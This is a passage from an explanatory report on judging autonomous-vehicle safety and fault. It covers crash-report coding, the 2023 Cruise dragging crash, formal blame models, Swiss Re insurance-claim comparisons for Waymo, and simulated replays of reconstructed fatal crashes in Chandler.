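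NHTSA staff have coded a larger set of 1,493 crashes from the same federal data. Wiacek (2026) presented the crash types in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, and Teoh and colleagues found them consistent with their own. In a related presentation, NHTSA (2026) lists right of way among the things its analysts recorded and states that it is making no safety claims. The agreement between the teams is reassuring about the coding, but neither team can recover information a company left out.

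### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a pedestrian started crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against the signal. She passed through the lane of a Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her forward and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

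Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The police had cited both the Nissan driver and the pedestrian, and concluded that the Nissan driver was "most at fault". Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete. He argues that an automated vehicle must still react reasonably when someone else starts a crash.

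The pedestrian suffered three harms, and each needs its own but-for test. The Nissan would have hit the pedestrian no matter who was driving the robotaxi, but not if the Nissan's driver had yielded or the pedestrian had waited for the signal.

Responsibility for the robotaxi's own impact is harder to judge. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. It commanded braking only 0.25 seconds before contact. A system that reacted only to her landing would have had to command braking instantly, but one that reacted when she came off the Nissan, 1.17 seconds before contact, would have had about 0.4 seconds to do so.

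Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It estimated that drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a driver who saw that impact would have had about 2.1 seconds to reach the brake, and only the quickest drivers would have reached it in time. A driver who was already wary of a pedestrian stranded in traffic would have had a better chance, since Exponent estimated a reaction time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected hazard.

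The robotaxi had not been driving warily. Koopman notes that it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. Its software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider that the two might collide. The robotaxi probably caused an extra impact that a wary driver would have avoided, though a typical driver probably would not have avoided it. Koopman criticises Exponent for judging the robotaxi sometimes as a reasonable human and sometimes as an immature robot.

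The dragging is the clearest of the three. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error it did not treat its position as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The Nissan's driver was still a but-for cause, because the pedestrian would not otherwise have been under the robotaxi. The decision to pull over was also a but-for cause, and a competent human driver would not have made it.

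A coder who has to give one answer for the whole crash would probably name the Nissan's driver, and the coding would then omit the dragging. According to Koopman's timeline, Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA and included it only in the 30-day report on November 2. Anyone coding the first two reports would have missed the harm for which the robotaxi was most responsible.

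### The Venice Boulevard crash of July 2026

Early on July 26, 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of an oncoming Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's federal report, which lists a serious injury to the pedestrian and alleged injuries to two Waymo riders, one moderate and one minor. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), police said a woman was critically injured and four other people complained of pain. The cause was still under investigation, and the public account of the sequence of events came from Waymo.

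If that account is right, the pedestrian would have been injured even if the Waymo had not been there, because the car hit her first. The riders would not have been injured if the car had stayed in its lane. They also would not have been injured if the Waymo had been somewhere else, but that is true of any vehicle in its place and is no reason to blame the Waymo. An analyst should ask whether another driver in the same position could have swerved or stopped in time, and would need to know how long the oncoming car was visible on the wrong side of the road. Neither account includes that information.

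If the police report confirms that the pedestrian was seriously hurt, Waymo will add this crash to the three already in its most serious category, because it counts injuries to anyone in the crash sequence. A reader who saw only the total might assume that a Waymo had injured her, but the total includes crashes that a Waymo was involved in without being responsible.

### Formal models of blame

Engineers and philosophers have proposed formal rules for assigning blame. The plastic-bag crash is a convenient test of these rules because three things contributed to it: the driverless car's needless braking, the short gap, and the phone.

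Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines a minimum gap behind another vehicle:

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The driver behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 15 + 1 + 28.9 − 14.1, or about 31 metres.

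The driver behind left 10 metres, so that driver is to blame under RSS. It doesn't matter that the driverless car braked for a bag, provided it braked no harder than B. This makes RSS useful to a company designing a car that should never be to blame for a crash. It is less useful for judging whether the car drove well, because a car could repeatedly brake for bags without being to blame for the resulting crashes.

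The but-for test gives almost the opposite result. If both cars can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. With a gap of 10 metres, an attentive driver who reacts in 1 second still covers 15 metres and crashes. With a proper gap of 31 metres, a driver who looks up from the phone after 2.5 seconds covers 37.5 metres and also crashes. Correcting either mistake alone would not have prevented the collision, so the driverless car's braking is the only factor that passes the test on its own.

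Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation deals with this problem by letting the analyst ask, within limits, whether a factor would have decided the outcome if other circumstances had been different. If the driver had been attentive, the short gap would have decided whether there was a crash, so the gap is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the phone. Halpern's 2015 revision instead treats the gap and the phone as two parts of a single cause. Neither version measures how much blame each factor deserves.

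The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, does produce percentages. Each factor's share of the blame is the fraction of all the possible orders of adding the factors in which adding that one makes the crash happen. Of the six orders here, the braking makes the crash happen in four, the gap in one and the phone in one. The driverless car therefore gets two thirds of the blame and the driver behind gets one third.

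But if the analyst divides the blame between the two vehicles instead of the three factors, each gets half. Under the first method, the driver behind would also have gotten half after making only one of the two mistakes, so making the second reduces that driver's share. This is a good reason to agree on what counts as a separate factor before using Shapley shares.

| Method | Driverless car | Driver behind |
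|---|---|---|
| RSS | Not to blame | To blame |
| But-for test, one factor at a time | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Cause | Cause |
| Shapley value, by factor | 67% | 33% |
| Shapley value, by vehicle | 50% | 50% |

All of these methods require someone to decide what proper driving would have been. Software may make the counterfactuals easier to test. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to convert the text and sketches in NHTSA's crash investigations into simulations. One aim is to identify the road user at fault and then check the answer by simulating a counterfactual version of the crash. Such a simulation can show whether a longer gap would have prevented a collision, but law or convention still has to determine how long a proper gap is.

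### Crashes that other people would have caused

Judging a fleet only by the crashes that were its fault would leave out much of what a good driver does. A defensive driver slows for a car that looks likely to run a red light and so avoids a crash that would have been the other driver's fault. A record of at-fault crashes would be the same whether or not the defensive driver had slowed.

This effect could be large. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 its benchmark implies. When two human drivers crash, usually one of them is mainly responsible, so other drivers would have caused about half of the 404, or 202. A fleet that never caused an intersection crash but was no better than average at avoiding other people's mistakes would still have had about 202. Even if other drivers caused all 15 of Waymo's crashes, Waymo avoided about 187 that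 would have been someone else's fault.

Something else, such as routes with fewer difficult turns, could explain part of that reduction, because the benchmark matches the parts of the city where Waymo drives but not the types of junction. The IIHS data also give weaker support. Teoh and colleagues counted 23 Waymo involvements in side-impact and angled crashes, compared with about 59 expected at the human rate. If other drivers cause half of such crashes, a fleet that caused none and had average luck with other drivers might have had about 29, which is close to Waymo's record.

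The results for all crash types together are more informative. Human drivers would be expected to have 192 crash involvements over Waymo's miles. With 1.8 vehicles in the average crash and one driver mainly responsible for each crash, the human driver would have been the primary contributor in about 107 of those involvements and another road user in about 85. Waymo was the primary contributor in 10 of its involvements, and another road user was in 54.

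| Primary contributor | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver or vehicle in question | 107 | 10 | 97 |
| Someone else | 85 | 54 | 31 |
| Total | 192 | 64 | 128 |

By this rough estimate, comparing only at-fault crashes would miss about a quarter of the crashes that Waymo avoided. If the companies' narratives led the coders to blame other drivers too often, the figure of 54 is too high and the fleet avoided more than 31 crashes of that kind.

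In Jang's analysis of collisions between vehicles crossing an intersection on straight paths, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Many of the driverless vehicles may have detected the danger and stopped but been hit anyway. Some may have been stopped where other drivers did not expect them.

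### Rear-end crashes from both sides

Rear-end crashes give critics the most reason to suspect that automated vehicles help cause crashes for which they are not blamed. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reported that in California, other vehicles had struck automated vehicles from behind in 73% of the crashes that automated vehicles had in autonomous mode. Rear-end collisions of any kind make up about a third of US crashes. According to Goodall's poster on the same research, the rate at which automated vehicles were struck had not obviously changed since reporting began in 2015, even as developers improved their software.

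A fleet that is struck from behind in a high share of its crashes isn't necessarily struck from behind at a high rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are struck from behind in 15 of them. A fleet that is also struck from behind 15 times over the same distance, but has only five other crashes, is struck from behind in 75% of its crashes.

However, *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) suggests a plausible mechanism for extra crashes, in which the automated vehicle brakes well for the vehicle in front, but the human driver behind may not react in time to the sudden deceleration.

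There is strong evidence that automated vehicles seldom run into other vehicles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, reported only one collision in which the Waymo struck the vehicle ahead, a simulated one in which the other vehicle cut in and braked. In the later IIHS data, Waymo's driverless vehicles rear-ended the other vehicle in two reportable two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate.

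Jang reached a similar result for all companies without using mileage. The method, quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times a group of vehicles is struck to estimate how much it is on the road. Human-driven vehicles strike and are struck equally often, but driverless vehicles struck others 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. If abrupt braking causes them to be struck more often, this ratio exaggerates their advantage. Jang doubts that it does, because driverless vehicles that were rear-ended were not stopped unusually often. But a car that is hit while braking is still moving, so this check could miss crashes caused by abrupt braking.

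Determining whether autonomous vehicles are struck more often than human drivers requires comparing rates. Teoh and colleagues found a 40% lower rate for Waymo, but this is based on only 13 two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate, so the difference could be due to chance.

In Waymo's larger data set, the fleet had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. Human drivers would have been struck in about half of those 169, or 85. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88, other vehicles struck the Waymo in about 78 of them. The fleet would then have been struck about as often as human drivers are, and nearly all of the reduction would come from running into other vehicles less often.

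Injury counts may make the fleet look safer than it is here, because an empty car has no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids most of that problem. Waymo had 34 such front-to-rear crashes, compared with 57 expected. The same calculation gives about 30 in which the Waymo was struck, compared with 28 or 29 for human drivers.

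These figures don't support the claim that driverless cars are rear-ended much more often than ordinary cars, but they also don't show the defensive benefit that appears at intersections. Odd braking could still have caused some crashes without raising the average rate of being struck, if smoother driving at other times prevented a similar number. The IIHS coders evidently thought that the vehicle in front was sometimes responsible. Across all companies, they judged the automated vehicle to be the primary contributor, or possibly so, in seven of 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes, although it was the striking vehicle in only three. To find out how often braking was to blame, investigators would need to know how hard each vehicle braked before it was hit and whether anything in the road justified it.

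## Using insurance claims to measure responsibility

People can file a liability claim against the company that runs a driverless vehicle if the vehicle injures them or damages their car. Companies write the crash narratives that IIHS and NHTSA analysts read, but they don't decide whether someone files a claim against them. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, have compared how often people file such claims against Waymo and against human drivers.

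### How a crash becomes a claim

Insurers call these claims "third-party" because they come from someone outside the insurance contract. A driver who asks their own insurer to repair their car makes a first-party claim, which the insurer pays under collision cover no matter who was responsible. A crash can produce no claims, or it can produce two or more because insurers count liability claims for damaged property separately from those for bodily injury.

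Suppose a driverless car changes lanes in San Francisco and scrapes a van. The van's owner reports the damage to the fleet's insurer, which opens a file and sets aside a reserve, the amount it expects to pay. An adjuster collects photographs, a repair estimate, witness statements, any police report and the car's sensor recordings, and judges how much of the loss is the fleet's responsibility. If the car moved into an occupied lane, the insurer pays the whole bill. If the van was drifting too, the adjuster may offer 60% of the bill. If the van caused the crash, the insurer refuses to pay and closes the file, unless the owner sues. The owner could instead have their own insurer pay for the repair, and that insurer could then try to recover the money from the fleet's insurer.

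People seldom demand money from the other party when they know that a crash was their own fault. The frequency of liability claims is therefore a rough measure of responsibility, whereas a crash count also includes cars that someone else ran into at a red light. The Venice Boulevard crash, for example, would appear in liability data only if someone demanded money from Waymo.

Waymo's rate of reported crashes is much higher than its rate of liability claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 crashes that Waymo reported under the SGO over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. Swiss Re's data, from an earlier period, show 0.43 liability claims per million miles. Waymo cites the claims data as evidence that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. That is probably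 true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because people also don't file claims when the damage is too minor to be worth the trouble.

### The Swiss Re studies

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) analysed claims from more than 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles and no bodily injury claims. For private passenger cars in the same zip codes, Swiss Re calculated 3.26 property damage claims and 1.11 bodily injury claims per million miles. According to Waymo, this baseline was based on over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving.

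A larger study added Los Angeles and Austin and covered 25.3 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the fleet had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. This human baseline was based on over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The study also compared Waymo with people driving vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

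| Comparison | Type of claim | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million miles, all drivers | Property damage | 3 | 12 | 76% | 29–95% |
| 3.8 million miles, all drivers | Bodily injury | 0 | 4 | 100% | 13–100% |
| 25.3 million miles, all drivers | Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| 25.3 million miles, all drivers | Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |
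| 25.3 million miles, newer cars | Property damage | 9 | 64 | 86% | 73–94% |
| 25.3 million miles, newer cars | Bodily injury | 2 | 20 | 90% | 64–99% |

The counts for 3.8 million miles are the published rates multiplied by that distance, and the expected counts for newer cars come from the published percentages. The ranges assume that Waymo's claims follow a Poisson distribution and that the baseline is exact.

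With two injury claims, the fleet's long-run average over this distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 claims. The fleet would have two or fewer claims about 2.5% of the time if the average were 7.2, and two or more equally rarely if it were 0.24. Human drivers would be expected to have 26 claims, so these limits are roughly 1% to 28% of the human rate, or a reduction of 72% to 99%. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole difference, but two claims are too few to support a figure as precise as 92%.

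The earlier finding of no injury claims was weaker still. Waymo wrote that its driver had "completely eliminated" them, but the human baseline implied only about four claims. A fleet with a true rate just 13% below the human rate would have had no injury claims about one time in 40. The two claims in the larger study confirm that the true rate was not zero.

Di Lillo and colleagues also analysed over 35 million miles of testing with a human specialist behind the wheel. Tseng, a blogger, quotes the paper's combined result for testing and driverless operation as 0.08 injury claims per million miles (95% interval 0.02 to 0.22), against a baseline of 1.09 for human drivers. That is three claims over 39.1 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 43. But the specialist was ready to take over on about nine tenths of those miles, so the result mainly describes the system and the specialist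 working together.

### Drivers of newer cars

Part of Waymo's advantage over the average driver could come from other drivers having older cars. Comparing Waymo with drivers of 2018 to 2021 models tests this, because these cars had modern driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and blind spot warning. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 86% lower than the rate for these drivers, and its rate of bodily injury claims was 90% lower.

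Drivers of the newer cars would have had about 64 property damage claims over Waymo's miles, compared with 78 for drivers overall, and about 20 injury claims, compared with 26. If the cars explained the whole difference, giving everyone a newer car would achieve about a fifth of Waymo's reduction in property damage claims and a quarter of its reduction in injury claims. They may not explain all of it, since people who buy newer cars also differ from other drivers in age, income and how they use their cars.

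Even the newest cars in this benchmark are now about five years old. The benchmark also includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, so it can't establish how Waymo compares with an attentive driver in a modern car.

### Claims that are late or still open

Injury claims may arrive months after a crash and take years to settle. In California, Arizona and Texas, an injured person generally has two years to sue. Actuaries allow for late claims with a development factor, which they estimate from earlier years of driving. If insurers have usually received 80% of a year's eventual claims by a certain date, and 20 claims have arrived by then, the expected final number is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25.

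Late claims matter more for a growing fleet because most of its miles are recent. About 85% of the driverless miles in the larger study were new since the earlier one, so a simple count of claims to date could have made Waymo look safer than it was. Di Lillo and colleagues wrote that they followed insurance industry practice to assess existing claims and predict future ones. But the usual development factors describe human drivers. Jang suggests that claims emerge faster for vehicles with sensors, but leaves modeling the difference to future work.

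Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when it announced the results. If both closed without payment, Waymo would have no paid injury claims. Two more claims would lower the reduction from 92% to 85%. The small number of claims creates more uncertainty than the outcome of these two.

### Payments that don't follow responsibility

An insurer sometimes pays a claim that it could probably defeat. Suppose someone demands $8,000 after a crash that the adjuster thinks was the claimant's fault. Defending a lawsuit would cost $10,000, and there is a 10% chance of losing and having to pay another $30,000. Fighting the claim would cost $13,000 on average, so the insurer saves money by paying.

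Insurers make the same calculation for human drivers, so it distorts the comparison only if the result differs for a driverless fleet. A large technology company may attract more speculative claims, and it may prefer a quiet settlement to a public trial. But it also has recordings of its crashes, which make weak claims easier to refuse. Readers can't tell from the published totals which effect is larger.

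An insurer's records can also miss small claims, because companies with large fleets often pay minor losses themselves and leave the rest to their insurer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes the Waymo figures in the earlier Swiss Re study as the company's own claims data. Those data could include claims that Waymo paid directly, but outsiders cannot check. Human drivers also settle some minor damage in cash, which lowers the human benchmark.

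The result would hold unless many claims were missing. If Waymo had quietly settled nine more property damage claims over the 25.3 million miles, its rate would still have been 77% below the human baseline. With 69 missing claims instead of nine, its rate would have matched the baseline.

A count of motor liability claims may also miss product liability claims if a company records them separately. *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a law-firm paper, calls the present liability system an awkward fit for driverless cars because its idea of driver fault doesn't cover decisions made by software. A victim may instead argue that the vehicle was defective. This omission is most likely to matter when one company builds the driving system and another operates the cars.

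### The human baseline

An insurer knows how many cars it covers and how many claims it receives, but it often has to estimate how far people drive. Chen and Shladover criticised the earlier study for using estimated annual mileage, which they warned could make the human baseline inaccurate.

Suppose that 100,000 insured cars produce 3,700 property damage claims in a year. If we estimate that each car covers 12,000 miles, the rate is 3.08 claims per million miles, about the same as the baseline in the larger study. If the true average is 10,000 miles, the rate is 3.70, and the estimate understates the driverless fleet's advantage. If it is 14,000 miles, the rate is 2.64, and the estimate overstates that advantage. An error of this size would change the number of avoided claims but not the finding that Waymo's claim rate is lower. Human drivers would have to travel more than eight times as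 far as Swiss Re estimated for their property damage claim rate to be as low as Waymo's.

Matching by zip code is also imprecise, because car insurance is normally based on where the owner lives, not where each trip takes place. A baseline for residents of central San Francisco includes their trips to quiet suburbs and leaves out commuters who crash in the centre but live elsewhere. Zip code matching captures some of the same risk as the location adjustment on Waymo's safety hub, but it may set the benchmark too low for the streets where Waymo does most of its driving. The baseline also omits uninsured drivers, and if they crash more than other people, leaving them out also makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

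The published totals aren't enough to recalculate the baseline. Dividing 600,000 claims by 125 billion miles gives 4.8 claims per million miles, while 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles gives 2.5. Yet the combined baseline for property damage and injury barely changed between the two studies, from about 4.4 to 4.1. The adjustment for location and changes in the underlying data presumably explain the discrepancy, but a reader would need Swiss Re's private records to check.

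State laws, such as the Texas bar on claimants who were mostly responsible, also affect the number of claims. In no-fault states such as Michigan and New York, injured people first turn to their own insurer for medical costs, and the law limits when they can sue the other driver. Waymo and the human drivers in the Swiss Re studies faced the same rules in each city, so most of this effect cancels out. Differences in state law would, however, distort a comparison between one company's claim rate in Phoenix and another's in Detroit.

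### Who produced the figures, and how much data insurers want

The earlier study, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), had three authors from Waymo and three from Swiss Re. They declared no competing financial interests when it appeared in the journal *Heliyon*, but their employers had a stake in the subject. In Waymo's announcement of the partnership (2022), a Swiss Re executive described its work as "enabling insurance of autonomous vehicles". Swiss Re also has a reason to want accurate figures, since a reinsurer that underestimates a risk loses money on it. But both sets of records are private, so independent researchers would need the companies' cooperation to audit the comparison.

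*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported that NAMIC, a US association of mutual insurance companies, still wants credible data on claim frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before its members charge different premiums for automated and human-driven miles.

"Credible" has a technical meaning here. When a city's own record is short, actuaries blend it with the average for all cities:

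blended rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

The weight Z on a city's own record equals the city's miles divided by the sum of those miles and a constant that is larger when the data are noisier. Jang calculated these weights from Waymo's SGO crash reports and found they ranged from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix. Phoenix had 2.90 reported crashes per million miles and the four cities together had 5.59, so the blended rate for Phoenix was 4.37. The weights imply a constant of about 56 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far in a city before the city's own record got half the weight. Claims are much rarer than reported crashes, so a claims record would probably need to cover far more miles to get the same weight. New software can also change the risk, which makes old miles a less reliable guide.

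By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than ten times the distance covered by the larger Swiss Re study. If the claim rates had stayed the same, human drivers would have had about 279 injury claims over that distance and Waymo about 21. The range for the reduction in injury claims would narrow from 72–99% to about 88–95%. Both Swiss Re studies cover only Waymo, so their results can't be applied to another company's vehicles.

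### Claims compared with police reports

Claims are better evidence than police reports for minor damage and for responsibility. Drivers who don't call the police about a crumpled door may still file a claim for it, so a claims baseline doesn't depend on a national estimate of crashes not reported to police. An adjuster also has to decide who should pay and in what proportion, while a police officer may not issue a citation.

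The IIHS data imply that Waymo was the primary contributor in about 91% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers would have been, close to the 88% and 92% reductions in claims. The IIHS coders relied on accounts that Waymo wrote, while the claims came from people who wanted Waymo to pay them. Biased accounts alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Waymo seems to cause so few crashes.

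Police reports are more useful than insurance claims for estimating how many crashes a fleet avoided. Claims against the fleet can't measure the benefit of defensive driving, because the claims it prevents would have been against other drivers. They also miss single-vehicle crashes that harm only the responsible driver and their car.

Claim frequency is also a poor measure of severity. The pedestrian whom the Cruise robotaxi dragged in 2023 could account for one bodily injury claim, the same as a passenger with a sore neck. Payments would differ, but they also depend on medical prices, lost earnings and the lawyers' skill, and the largest cases often take the longest to settle. Police usually grade injuries soon after a crash and record where and when it happened, so researchers can match crashes to the conditions in which the fleet drove.

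## Reconstructing human crashes and replaying them with the system driving

Driverless cars have had few fatal crashes to study, but human drivers have fatal crashes every day. Engineers can reconstruct one of those crashes and simulate it with an automated system in place of one of the drivers. This lets them estimate whether the system would have avoided that particular crash, which they can't do from a crash rate. The result depends on how accurately they reconstruct the crash and on what the simulation leaves out.

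### What the evidence can establish

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's system on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They asked state and city agencies for police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements, data from the vehicles' recorders and any surveillance video. Engineers use these records to reconstruct each vehicle's speed and path in the seconds before impact.

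Skid marks give a speed through a simple formula:

speed in mph = √(30 × drag factor × skid length in feet)

The drag factor describes how well the tyres grip the road. In an example from *Crash Reconstruction Puzzler* (Kwasnoski, 2003), a drag factor of 0.80 and a 140-foot skid give a speed of just under 58 mph, which the police round down to 57. If the officer overstated the drag factor by 5% and the skid length by a foot, the speed is still 56 mph, because speed depends on the square root of each, which halves small percentage errors. But an engineer estimating the drag factor from photographs may only be able to place it between 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a speed anywhere from 50 to 58 mph.

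The formula also gives only a minimum speed, because tyres start to leave marks after braking begins and the calculation assumes that the car skidded to a stop. If the car was still doing 30 mph when it hit something at the end of the same skid, it started at about 65 mph.

Most newer cars carry an event data recorder, which saves speed and accelerator and brake use for the five seconds before a serious crash. NHTSA estimates in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have one that meets its rules. In *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS Crash Tests*, Ruth, King and colleagues found that the recorded speeds in cars IIHS had crashed were within 4% of the laboratory's measurements.

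The recorders' main weakness is that they miss some of what happens before a crash. They take two readings a second, so a car at 35 mph travels nearly 8 metres between readings. Researchers working for NHTSA found that five seconds of data was too short to capture the start of evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes and 80% of rear-end crashes. NHTSA has ordered carmakers to record 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* (2026), the requirement won't begin to phase in until September 2028.

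If a crash was filmed, an engineer can estimate a car's speed by measuring the distance between two fixed points on the road and counting the frames the car takes to pass between them. At 30 frames a second, a car that covers 10 metres in 20 frames is travelling at 15 metres per second, and miscounting by one frame changes the result by about 5%. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used this method on 143 crashes in China filmed by roadside or dashboard cameras.

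Without video, an engineer often can't tell where the other traffic was, what blocked a driver's view or exactly when a light changed. Few police files contain enough evidence to time a turn to a tenth of a second. Small errors matter most when a crash was barely avoidable. In the hypothetical crash with the turning van, the car that braked after half a second stopped less than a metre short. If the van had turned a tenth of a second later, the car would have been 1.6 metres closer and would have hit it at about 8 mph.

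### Putting the system in the driver's place

The engineer can't simply start the automated car where the human driver was. Suppose someone doing 60 mph in a 40 mph zone reached an intersection just as another driver ran a red light. An automated car that kept to the limit, starting from the same point 200 metres back, would arrive 3.7 seconds later, after the other driver had cleared the intersection. The simulation would show an avoided crash, but only by luck, since arriving later could just as easily put the car in someone else's path.

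Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the automated car's start so that it would meet the same danger:

1. Load the reconstructed crash into the simulator.
2. Find where the human driver was during any attempt to avoid the crash.
3. Extend that driver's earlier course as if the other vehicle were not there.
4. Find where and when the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted.
5. Time the automated car's normal driving so that it would also meet the other vehicle.
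6. Move its start back until the other vehicle is out of sensor range, then run the simulation and let the system react.

The researchers used the software Waymo was running in February 2021, with simulated sensors that had a realistic range, field of view and delay. The other vehicle kept to its course and never braked or swerved, even if its real driver had. They ran each replay five times and kept the worst result, although the repeats barely differed. If they didn't know exactly when a light had turned amber, they tried times half a second apart and again kept the worst result.

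### Scoring a crash that still happens

A replayed crash is avoided if there is no contact, mitigated if it is less severe than the original, unchanged if it is about as severe, and exacerbated if it is more severe. To compare severity, analysts fit an injury-risk curve to records of past crashes. The curve gives the probability of a given injury at each collision speed.

Suppose ten cars hit cyclists at 40 km/h, a speed at which the curve gives a 30% risk of serious injury. We would expect three serious injuries. Now suppose a system avoids six of the crashes and slows the other four to 20 km/h, where the risk is 8%. The expected number of serious injuries falls to 0.32, so the system has avoided 60% of the crashes but 89% of the serious injuries. Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019), in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, used the general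 form of this calculation:

expected injuries = sum over speeds of (crashes at that speed × injury risk at that speed)

For collisions between vehicles, Scanlon and colleagues used each vehicle's sudden change in velocity and the direction of the force. Direction matters because a side impact is more dangerous than a frontal one with the same change in velocity. For pedestrians and cyclists, they used the speed and angle of impact. They scored each crash by the person at greatest risk.

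### The Chandler results

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Scanlon and colleagues obtained records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. The remaining 91 crashes involved 166 parties, counting only the first two road users to collide in each. The researchers excluded 56 parties because a Waymo car could not replace a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, heavy vehicle, or car with a trailer. They excluded another 19 because the speed limit was above 45 mph or Waymo's map did not cover the route. That left 91 drivers to replace in 72 crashes. Of those drivers, 52 had started the crash and 39 had to respond to it.

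| Type of crash | Initiator replays, all avoided | Responder replays | Avoided | Mitigated | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the original drivers had run red lights, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted off the road. Waymo's system avoided these crashes by stopping at the lights, waiting for a gap and staying in its lane, without ever having to brake or steer urgently. The replays don't show what mistakes of its own the system might make.

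As responder, the system avoided 32 of 39 crashes, or 82%. If these crashes are like a random sample of future ones, the 95% range is about 67% to 91%. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the car, twice at traffic lights and once while the car was travelling at a constant speed. Waymo announced in *Replaying real life* that its system had avoided or mitigated every crash except these three.

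The four mitigated crashes varied widely in how much their severity fell. All four began when someone turned left across the car's path. In one, where the turning vehicle was a motorcycle, the impact speed fell only from 43 mph in the original crash to 35 mph in the replay, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37%. In another, the speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk from 11% to 0.7%.

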